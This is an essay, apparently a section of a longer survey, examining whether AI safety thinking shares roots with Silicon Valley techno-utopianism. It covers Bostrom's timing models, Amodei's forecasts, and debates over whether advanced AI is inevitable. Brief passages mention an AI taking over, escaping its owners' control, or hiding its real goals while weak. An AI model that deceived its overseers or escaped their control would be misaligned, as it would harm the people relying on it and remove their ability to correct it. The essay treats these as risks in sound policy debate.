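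Kevin Kelly's best objection is to what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can find out how cells age just by thinking about it. Experiments on living things take months or years, and a physicist a thousand times cleverer would still need a particle collider. AI's results in mathematics do not refute this, because mathematicians don't need laboratories.

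Kelly's criticism of thinkism bears on how fast an intelligence explosion could go. In terms of Bostrom's equation, he is arguing that recalcitrance is high, because improving an AI takes experiments as well as ideas. But many of those experiments run on computers and can go much faster than experiments that have to wait for cells to age. Slow science also doesn't rule out a takeover, since a machine might do enormous harm with existing technology. Kelly's argument is a stronger objection to the belief that a superintelligence will cure every disease within weeks.

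Kelly put the chance of a takeover by superhuman AI above zero and supported work on friendly AI. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some attention but should not govern policy on everything else. By that comparison, how much attention AI deserves depends on how likely a takeover is, and Kelly's low estimate relied partly on the objections that have since failed.

### Marc Andreessen's manifesto

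Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He was much more hostile than Kelly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and life, and listed "existential risk" first among its names, ahead of "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Fortune (2023) called the manifesto a defence of "infinite growth and libertarian capitalism".

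Andreessen argued that growth makes nearly everything better and that technology is the only lasting source of growth. He believed AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so he called the deaths that would result from slowing it down "a form of murder".

Andreessen's argument against delaying AI leaves out the deaths that AI might cause. Suppose a year's delay would cost 10 million lives but give researchers time to reduce the chance of AI killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save lives on average if it cut that chance by more than 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or one in 800. The real reduction might be smaller, or zero, but Andreessen needs to argue for that, and his manifesto contains no estimate of the risk.

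In a June essay, Andreessen (2023) justified ignoring the risk of superintelligence by writing that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". But people can own a machine without controlling it, as in Wiener's example of the factory owner.

Andreessen's links to the Californian ideology are unusually clear. His manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Kelly, Kurzweil, Stewart Brand of the Whole Earth Catalog, and Rossetto, who had responded angrily to Barbrook and Cameron in the 1990s. On 17 January 2025, Andreessen gave an interview to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who later rebroadcast it in *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (Douthat 2025). Schneider reports that Andreessen called the ideology "real and correct" in the interview and added that Silicon Valley had always embodied a version of it.

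In the same interview, Andreessen said federal money, which Al Gore had championed in the Senate, had paid for the supercomputers and early Internet work at his university. Barbrook and Cameron had cited similar public funding in their case against the Californian ideology. Andreessen evidently saw no contradiction between this funding and his faith in markets.

### Does their rejection clear AI safety of the charge?

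Andreessen's contempt for existential risk, like the other dismissals, doesn't by itself show that AI safety has different intellectual roots from Silicon Valley techno-utopianism. People who share most of an outlook often argue most bitterly about the rest. Martin Luther and the Pope, for example, rejected each other's conclusions, though both were Christians.

The spokesmen also disagreed among themselves. Joy quoted Kurzweil, one of Andreessen's patron saints, as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". Kelly acknowledged that Elon Musk and Bill Gates were among the people worried about superhuman AI. Lanier, Brown and Duguid are poor examples of the ideology, because they objected to technological determinism much as the ideology's critics do.

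The dismissals are better evidence on the narrower question of whether the case for slowing or regulating AI depends on trusting markets. Andreessen's faith in markets and growth led him to oppose precaution, while Joy had to question commercial competition to argue for it, so that dependence is hard to defend. This does not clear the safety teams inside AI companies of trusting markets, because their employers may fear superintelligence and still plan to sell it.

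Critics can reply that both sides believe in transformative technology, as Brennan observed of Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Andreessen, for example, wrote that humanity was "poised for an intelligence takeoff". Kelly thought no earlier invention would match AI's power to change the world. Even Lanier shared his opponents' belief in "huge and sudden changes" from technology.

Barbrook and Cameron also believed in transformative technology, so that belief does not distinguish the ideology they were attacking from their own views. It does not settle whether AI will be safe either, since people who hold it have reached opposite conclusions.

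The reply is stronger as a complaint about what people focus on. In 2000, Lanier noticed that Americans were borrowing money they didn't need because credit-rating programs rewarded it. He thought people were making themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart. This harm didn't require superintelligence, and neither promises of abundance nor warnings of extinction give people much reason to look for it.

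## Do AI safety writers still expect a technological utopia?

The belief that technology brings progress has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that technology tends to improve people's lives. Most people who have benefited from vaccines or washing machines probably accept this, and it allows for exceptions such as nerve gas. The strong version is that technology will deliver a near-perfect future if nothing goes wrong. This conditional techno-utopianism is compatible with fear of AI, because someone can believe that superintelligence will either kill everyone or end disease, poverty and perhaps ageing.

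Ordinary optimism about research is different from both. An oncologist who expects a new drug to give patients another six months is relying on trial results, and doesn't need a view about technology in general. Hoping that AI will help find new medicines doesn't make a safety researcher a utopian.

### Bostrom's sums on delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how much humanity loses by developing slowly. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to have about 10^13 stars. Each star might power computers performing 10^42 operations a second, and he estimated that a human brain performs about 10^17. The number of simulated people who could live at one time is therefore:

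10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each simulated person lives for a century, delaying colonisation of the supercluster by a century means about 10^38 fewer lives, and a one-second delay means about 10^29 fewer. Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated person could have experiences. With ten billion biological people around each star, every second of delay still means more than 10^13 (ten trillion) fewer lives.

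Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should concentrate on safety, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to speed up technology. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody could realistically change the date of colonisation by more than decades. If a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years, raising the chance that it ever exists by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom put the figure at over 10 million.

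Bostrom shared the Extropians' goal of spreading through space but reversed the usual conclusion that faster is better. A utilitarian who accepts his calculations should be willing to wait far longer for superintelligence than almost anyone else would. The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on a mirror of the EA Forum, writers now mostly use it for what is lost by never expanding into space, or by doing so badly, rather than by delaying.

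The sums assume that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, since a civilisation able to colonise the supercluster would probably also be able to provide decent conditions. But it might not want to, and could fill the galaxies with miserable workers. So the argument requires some confidence that greater power will bring tolerable treatment, though it doesn't require perfect lives.

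### Bostrom's case for people now alive

The conclusion that speed hardly matters depends on counting people who would otherwise never exist. In the 2003 essay, Bostrom also considered "person-affecting" views, which count only people who exist or will exist anyway. On these views, speed matters much more because people alive today could die of old age before the benefits arrive.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked this case out in detail. He rejected the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so he thought a better comparison was risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He supposed that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400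 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. But a gamble can raise the average and still be a bad one. Bostrom himself noted that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the danger. If that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and 2.5 percent of people die each year of other causes, waiting is worthwhile by his formula until the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent. Many people would be appalled to accept a risk that high. By the same formula, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and about nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

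Bostrom then made the model more realistic by adding risk aversion, changing rates of safety progress and tests of the finished system. His practical advice was "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then perhaps pause before full deployment. Researchers would learn fastest once they could study the real system, so in many versions of the model the best pause is a few months or years. He also warned that a badly run moratorium could push the work into secret or military projects.

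Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called Bostrom's paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom argued that older people should generally want an earlier AI launch because they have less time to wait. But Häggström, who is 58, says he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom limited his claims in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he said he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but had set it aside and might never write it. One commenter predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor to support acceleration despite the disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

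In both papers, Bostrom expected superintelligence to make life enormously better if it went well. He recommended almost unlimited patience in one and considerable haste in the other because he was considering the interests of different groups of people. So expecting utopia doesn't determine how cautious someone should be.

### Amodei's predictions and Brautigan's poem

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the most detailed utopian forecast by anyone in AI safety in October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could exist as early as 2026. He predicted that AI would then compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. His guesses at the results included:

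- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's and most genetic disease
- prevention or cure of most mental illness
- a doubling of the human lifespan to 150

He added that if people lived to 150, further advances might come in time to let them live as long as they wanted, though he saw no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

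Amodei reasoned that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He concluded that many similar discoveries could already be made if enough clever people looked for them. He also accepted much of Kevin Kelly's objection to "thinkism". Because experiments take time, he was very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

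The prediction about lifespan is the weakest. Amodei pointed out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But he acknowledged that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Saving children doesn't slow ageing, so this trend is poor evidence that anyone will live to 150. The drugs he mentioned that lengthen the lives of rats are more relevant.

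Amodei was less confident about politics. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy or peace, since it could improve propaganda and surveillance. He also admitted that his hopes for fairer courts and better public services might be "unrealistically utopian". Even so, he described risks as "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, which is very close to the strong version of the progress assumption. He ended by suggesting that humanity already tended towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could speed up this movement.

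Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" takes its title from "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", a poem Richard Brautigan published in San Francisco in 1967. The poem imagines a meadow where animals and computers live in harmony and people, freed from work, return to nature. It is a clear example of the Bay Area counterculture's hopes for computers, although some readers take it as ironic. The title is good evidence of a cultural connection, but whether Amodei's forecast about cancer comes true depends on biology.

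### What Amodei added in 2026

Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is mainly about danger. It begins with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. According to a summary on Meetup, an events site, the first two of his five categories of risk are that the country of geniuses might have hostile goals of its own and that it might follow instructions and help terrorists. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he also warned of massive job losses. In a passage Lockwood reproduces, Amodei estimated that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without help.

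UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* describes Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as a shift from optimism to sobriety. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, which seems more accurate. Amodei had already written in 2024 that he thought and talked a lot about risk. The adolescence metaphor is also still optimistic, because a teenager who survives adolescence normally becomes an adult. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Mowshowitz liked the remedies less, objecting that Amodei endorsed the race to build powerful AI and ruled out doing much to stop it.

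### Writers who want superintelligence left unbuilt

People can want to stop superintelligence now and still hope for a technological utopia later. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but Bostrom reads them as favouring it eventually, after a very long delay and with genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition.

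Other writers leave utopia out of their arguments. Bill Joy called for relinquishing dangerous research without promising a paradise afterwards, and he asked people to give up benefits they might otherwise have had. In 2023 Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence, argued that building one is riskier than Russian roulette. This differs from Bostrom's comparison with surgery mainly because surgery may cure a patient who survives it, while surviving Russian roulette brings no benefit. People who think superintelligence offers nothing they badly need will naturally prefer the comparison with roulette.

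### O'Sullivan on promises and threats

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the promise and the threat of superintelligence serve the same people. In his view, AI executives make themselves look indispensable by warning of extinction, justify enormous spending by racing to build AGI, and avoid democratic oversight by claiming a special responsibility for it. Sam Altman, for example, warns about the dangers of AGI while OpenAI tries to build it. When OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and he soon returned. O'Sullivan took this as proof that profit mattered more than saving humanity.

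The promise has commercial value. Maréchal points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors in June 2026 relied heavily on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. Warnings can have commercial value too, since a company that can credibly say its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

This explains the executives' behaviour better than the campaigners'. A ban on superintelligence would stop OpenAI from building the product it is working on, so people who demand one hardly serve its interests, even if their warnings give it some free publicity. O'Sullivan's proposals include making developers demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, and many safety campaigners want much the same. He also granted that the rationalists' abstract reasoning had clarified questions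 of control.

O'Sullivan also complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. He described Amazon warehouses where handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their toilet breaks, and content moderators traumatized by watching abuse. These harms are serious and don't require superintelligence. But he didn't show that governments would protect these workers better if they worried less about extinction. The two concerns may compete for money and parliamentary time, but a legislature can regulate warehouses and AI laboratories in the same year.

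### Caution without the utopia

Bostrom's simplest model offers a way to test whether the case for caution needs the utopian premise. Keep the 40 years that people now have left, and make the benefits of superintelligence smaller:

| Remaining years after a successful launch | Highest risk of killing everyone that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1,400 (Bostrom's assumption) | 97% |
| 117 (a 33-year-old who lives to Amodei's 150) | 66% |
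| 60 | 33% |
| 40 (no gain) | 0% |

The prospect of utopia gives people now alive a reason to accept a risk of extinction. Without it in the model, any such risk is too high unless superintelligence improves life in some other way. Waiting also does less harm, because most of the harm consists of deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder depends on the same expected benefits.

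People can also be cautious about AI without being optimistic about the distant future. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) began a talk on superintelligence with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Even someone who expects nothing good from technology can learn from this that experts may badly underestimate what they have built.

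Leaving utopia out of the argument weakens the claim that preventing extinction matters more than everything else. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, about as many as are now lost in 15 months. That benefit is enormous, but it no longer outweighs everything that could be done about poverty or disease. Bostrom similarly concluded in 2003 that, for anyone who counts only existing people and doesn't expect them to live long enough to benefit from colonising space, preventing extinction would be a very important concern "but not completely dominating".

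Building superintelligence is much harder to defend without the utopia. One possible defence is that it might protect people from other catastrophes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off danger of launching AGI with the dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. This defence requires AGI to remove more danger than it adds, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped in 1999 when he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology. A company such as Anthropic could also argue, without relying on a utopia, that if it stopped, somebody less careful would build the same thing.

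## Is advanced AI inevitable?

A company that builds AGI because somebody less careful would otherwise do so is assuming that nobody can stop it. Writers who call AI inevitable may mean any of four things:

- AGI is possible.
- Somebody will build it eventually.
- Somebody will build it soon, whatever anyone does.
- Its effects on society are already fixed.

People often move from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own evidence. Supersonic passenger flight is possible, for example, yet no airline has offered it since Concorde retired in 2003. Only the claim that AGI will arrive soon helps the company, because the possibility that somebody will build it in 200 years is no reason to build it now.

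In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti (2026) suggests replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. Almost anything will happen if *n* is large enough. Thermodynamics makes human extinction inevitable in the very long run, but people don't treat that as a reason to die now.

### Dafoe on the kinds of technological determinism

Scholars usually apply the phrase "technological determinism" to other people's views, as a criticism. The political scientist Allan Dafoe took the idea more seriously in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that the Cornell department where he started his doctorate had dismissed determinism as a straw man. Researchers in that tradition studied inventions in detail and saw people arguing over designs. The bicycle, for instance, could have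 ended up looking different.

Dafoe wanted to explain patterns that are hard to see over short periods, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He compared the dispute to one among scientists who study waves. Those who study wind and falling rocks would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who notices that the water rises when the moon is overhead, even if the colleague can't yet say why. In his view, individual decisions explain a lot in the short term, but competition explains more over centuries.

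He separated several ideas that critics tend to lump together:

- **Technological politics:** people build their political aims into things. Paris's straight boulevards made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
- **Technological momentum:** a large system becomes hard to change once people have invested in it, as with American cities laid out for cars.
- **Unintended consequences:** each invention has effects that nobody foresaw, so history drifts without anyone choosing its direction.
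- **Military-economic adaptationism:** competition for wealth and security pushes societies towards whatever technology works best.

The claim that AGI is possible is about physics and engineering, so it doesn't belong on this list. The claim that somebody will eventually build it fits military-economic adaptationism well. The claim that it will arrive early applies the same theory to a span of a few years or decades, over which Dafoe expects individual decisions to matter more. None of the four theories gives much support to the claim that AGI's effects are fixed. If people can design their politics into a technology, and early investments are hard to undo, then what they build first matters. Unintended consequences make the effects hard to predict but don't make them fixed.

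### How competition limits choice

Dafoe's mechanism works roughly as follows:

1. An invention makes a new way of living, producing or fighting possible. Nobody has to adopt it.
2. One group does adopt it and becomes richer or stronger.
3. That group can now outcompete, threaten or conquer its neighbours.
4. The neighbours adopt the invention too, or lose their resources to those who have.

Competitive pressure can work without a war, because governments and companies anticipate the consequences of falling behind. Dafoe compared this to aviation, where engineers test wings in a wind tunnel that imitates the conditions that could destroy a plane, instead of building one plane after another and watching them crash. Leaders who fear a stronger rival run a similar test in their heads.

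Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the state gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them a stipend not to make guns. Dafoe exaggerates when he says the technology was forgotten, since many farmers kept matchlocks to scare animals off their crops, but Japan did stay out of the arms race for some 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to wave when they wanted the shelling to stop. Within about 15 years a revolution had put modernisers in power.

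British electricity is a milder case. Britain had a patchwork of small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited the British taste for local democracy. It moved to a national grid when the pressure of war made this system too expensive. In the interview, Dafoe dated the change to the Second World War, but Britain built most of the grid between the wars.

The Japanese case suggests that one country can't refuse a powerful technology forever while its rivals develop it, but that it can refuse for generations if those rivals are far away or uninterested. An agreement among all the serious rivals might have much the same effect as distance. So if competition continues and building AGI helps the builder, the mechanism makes AGI very likely but not inevitable.

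Safety researchers doubt the second condition. In his thesis, Dafoe put selection by the environment above military and economic selection, because a civilisation can beat all its neighbours and still exhaust the land it lives on. A superintelligence that killed its makers would be a similar failure, and competition could reward each step towards it up to the last. Leaders who understood this would have no reason to race, but others might still do so because they believed they would win.

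### What Dafoe thinks people can still shape

Dafoe did not conclude that people should leave technology alone. He became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that people trying to shape history need an accurate idea of where the system will resist change, so they can focus on work whose effects will last.

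People can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Somebody could have invented the seatbelt before the car, and drivers would not have had to wait decades for it. Researchers can also prepare a defence in advance, such as a vaccine, or make a safer substitute cheap enough to win on price, as people have hoped to do with solar power. Dafoe thinks the whole field of AGI safety is a bet of this type, in which researchers do a bit more safety work than the market would pay for, and do it a bit earlier.

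Dafoe gave some good reasons to doubt such bets. Someone has to find two workable paths, though finding even one is valuable enough to start a business on. Then they have to predict where each path leads, including the later inventions that will build on it. And companies may have been about to do the work anyway. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But a chatbot that ignores its users is a bad product, so without those researchers, he suggested, companies might have solved the problem perhaps two years later.

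His answer was to look for problems that the market won't solve in time. An AI that hides its real goals may cause little trouble while it is weak, so companies have less reason to study deception before it becomes dangerous. He also advised thinking carefully before investing huge sums in infrastructure, because momentum makes it difficult to change course later, though much of that investment has already begun for AI.

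### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives a careful version of the claim that somebody will eventually build AGI. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

The conjecture assumes that development continues, so it would not apply after extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Bostrom also listed two ways it could be false. A technology might be consistent with physics but too difficult for anyone ever to build, or people might be able to build it but never do so, even though other research continued. A permanent worldwide ban on AGI would be an example of the second.

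He doubts such exceptions because general progress makes neglected technologies easier. Better instruments and a deeper understanding of nature may eventually make a project possible with very little effort. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, which would have to catch smaller and smaller projects over time, but a much smaller one for a 20-year pause.

Bostrom's conjecture set no date, and he denied that having a capability means using it. He also allowed that the Industrial Revolution might not happen if history ran again. The conjecture is therefore compatible with almost everything that people who want to slow AI down ask for.

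### Mechanize and the roaring stream

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate entire jobs, makes the much stronger claim that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physics and economic incentives. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than to a ship's captain, and argues that people can put barriers in the stream's way but the water will still reach the bottom.

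People who think technological advances are inevitable point to two kinds of evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886 on different sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Second, separate civilisations develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a hereditary nobility in a society that had had no contact with Europe for more than 10,000 years.

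Simultaneous discovery shows that removing one inventor seldom changes much; without Bell, people would still have had telephones. It doesn't show what would have happened if governments on both sides of the Atlantic had banned telephones, because nobody tried. The comparison with Mexico is also selective. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay animals but not on carts, and they never smelted iron, so similar problems did not always lead to the same technology.

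Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint on nuclear power doesn't count as a counterexample to inevitability, because coal, oil and gas do roughly the same job. They admit that human cloning is a real counterexample, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They think the fair test is a technology with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable benefits, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built. They add that Britain failed to stop the export of its industrial machinery and that the American campaign against strong encryption collapsed within five years.

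That is a reasonable test, but it makes the theory narrower than the stream metaphor suggests, because it covers only technologies that quickly make their owners much stronger. The dispute is over whether superintelligence would do this or would escape its owners' control. The theory also allows for delay. Barnett and colleagues treat delay as minor because the technology arrives eventually, but in Bostrom's 2026 models a few months or years of delay could make an enormous difference to whether people survive.

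Their essay ends by arguing that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable, and invites software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". In a section-by-section rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute objected that calling technologies inevitable excuses people who choose to speed up harmful ones, and cited renewable energy as evidence that people can steer technology. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought the argument ignored the possibility of humanity becoming better coordinated. He wrote that a civilisation that acted with intention could choose which of the possible inventions to pursue. He is right that nothing rules this out, but it won't help much if AGI arrives before humanity learns to coordinate.

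### How strong are the forecasts?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) challenge the certainty that transformative AI will arrive. They divide believers into a strong camp, who think it must come, and a weak camp, who think it probably will. They place Bostrom in the weak camp and Kurzweil in the strong camp, along with Sam Altman, who in 2021 called the coming technological future "unstoppable".

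In their view, anyone who expects AGI soon has to assume that machine intelligence is feasible and that people could recognise it, that history offers patterns reliable enough to extend, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They express the last assumption with a simple comparison. Let *B* be the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further progress, and *I* the growth of innovations that overcome them:

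- *B* > *I* gives stagnation.
- *B* = *I* gives steady progress.
- *B* < *I* gives accelerating progress, and perhaps a Singularity.

Some evidence points towards stagnation. Fisher and Severini cite an economic study which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, maintaining the same pace of progress would take eight times as much research effort after 39 years. But AI could supply the extra effort, and people who expect an intelligence explosion think it will. Sceptics' forecasts have also gone wrong. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who thinks growth usually levels off, expected internet users to level off at about 72 percent of the population, but the figure is now about 92 percent in the United States.

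Fisher and Severini are wrong to treat endless exponential growth as a requirement for AGI, since steady progress could also get there. Later results have also undermined some of their doubts. They repeat the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour won't do better than humans, but AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

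Fisher and Severini's historical argument is more damaging. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided Kurzweil's grand laws and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and that the more recent survey had a response rate of only 31 percent. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer. Bostrom may therefore have been repeating the beliefs of a community he was trying to distance himself from, which would be a concrete example of the inheritance that critics allege. The example matters less now that people can judge machine abilities directly.

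They end by warning that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace, an AI forecaster, and Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, have each collected cases in which people limited or abandoned a technology that somebody wanted. These cases disprove the idea that people always build whatever they can. A case is a useful guide to AI only if the technology was valuable and the restraint lasted.

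| Technology | Benefit to anyone who broke ranks | Visibility of the work | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Small laboratories, but a cloned child would attract attention | About 30 years so far |
| Nuclear power | Large, but with substitutes | Very high | Decades in some countries, while China kept building |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, since they are hard to aim | Low | Treaty in force since 1975, with massive Soviet cheating |
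| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Moderate | Never complete, but only nine countries have them |
| Strep A vaccine trials in the United States | Large for patients | High | From the 1970s to the 2000s |
| Gene-splicing experiments | Large for science | High among a few laboratories | Less than a year, then research under rules |
| Firearms in Japan | Small until foreigners came | High | About 200 years, and only partial |

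The most surprising of Grace's examples is the vaccine against strep A, bacteria that kill roughly half a million people a year. American regulators kept strep A vaccines out of human trials for decades after an early trial raised fears that vaccination could cause rheumatic fever. A cautious regulator with a large market can evidently hold back something very useful without a world treaty. But armies had nothing to gain from this vaccine, so there was no military pressure to develop it, and people may well have died because of the restraint.

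Biological weapons are the most worrying case. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme, which Western governments properly understood only after a scientist defected in 1989. A laboratory that makes biological weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Other signatories probably found restraint easier because many of the most powerful had nuclear weapons instead.

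Advanced AI is more useful than almost anything in the table, and closest to nuclear weapons in its appeal to governments. It is also fairly visible for now. Borretti asks how something inevitable can be so centralised, and counts only two companies at the frontier, both in one city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He should also have counted Google DeepMind, but far more than three countries have considered building a nuclear bomb. Borretti mentions Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia, none of which has the bomb.

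He exaggerates when he calls nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere", and AI development may become harder to detect. If training a dangerous model becomes as cheap as running today's models is now, inspectors will have to look for something much smaller than a giant data centre. People have held back from technologies for decades, but there is no clear case of them permanently giving up one that was immensely useful, easy to hide and without a substitute, so a pause on AI has better precedents than a permanent ban.

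### "If we don't, someone else will"

Politicians hear the argument that advanced AI is inevitable mostly from companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often presented its development as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". According to the study, this thinking led Senator Richard Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not pass laws to slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

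The belief that advanced AI is inevitable is good for business. jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, calls it essential to fundraising, since investors are paying billions for a technology whose uses nobody has fully worked out. This commercial benefit doesn't make the belief false, since NVIDIA would sell more chips whether AGI was inevitable or merely looked likely.

Safety researchers have also relied on the premise that advanced AI is inevitable, as Yudkowsky did in 1998 with his image of an unstoppable truck. Safety-minded companies still use a milder form when they argue that it is better for them to be at the frontier than for somebody worse. That argument depends on how the race between developers works. Borretti thinks the assumption is much more widespread. He says that typical safety organisations announce on their websites that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years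 and that their staff are working to make this go right, but don't mention stopping it.

Borretti quotes Nate Soares, who called aligned superintelligence "our best bet" for turning the universe's resources into flourishing. Soares is a poor example of the fatalism he has in mind, because Soares and Yudkowsky want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI scientists who also testified in the Senate hearings, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *The future will be weirder than that*, an EA Forum post, treats a deliberate halt as one of two plausible futures, and as the correct choice until people know how to make AI safe.

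AI safety doesn't depend on advanced AI being inevitable, and a large part of the field argues that it isn't. Borretti's criticism is fairer as a description of what people leave out. His example is mass unemployment. If AI did all the work, the state could tax it and pay everyone an income, but would no longer depend on its citizens' labour and might eventually stop paying. People who think superintelligence is coming regardless start designing laws and institutions to prevent this. Borretti thinks no such institution would hold, and that the obvious alternative is not to build superintelligence. He may be too pessimistic about institutions, but people who rule out stopping in advance won't find out whether it was the better option.

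### Do institutions set the pace?

Even if AGI arrives soon, its effects may not follow automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. An earlier version of the argument, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

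The 2026 essay charts views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its use. It reserves "technological determinism" for people who take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks, and who think superintelligence will remove those bottlenecks. It places many AI chief executives in this group, citing the prediction of a century's progress in a few years. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who made such a prediction about biology but also accepted that experiments take time.

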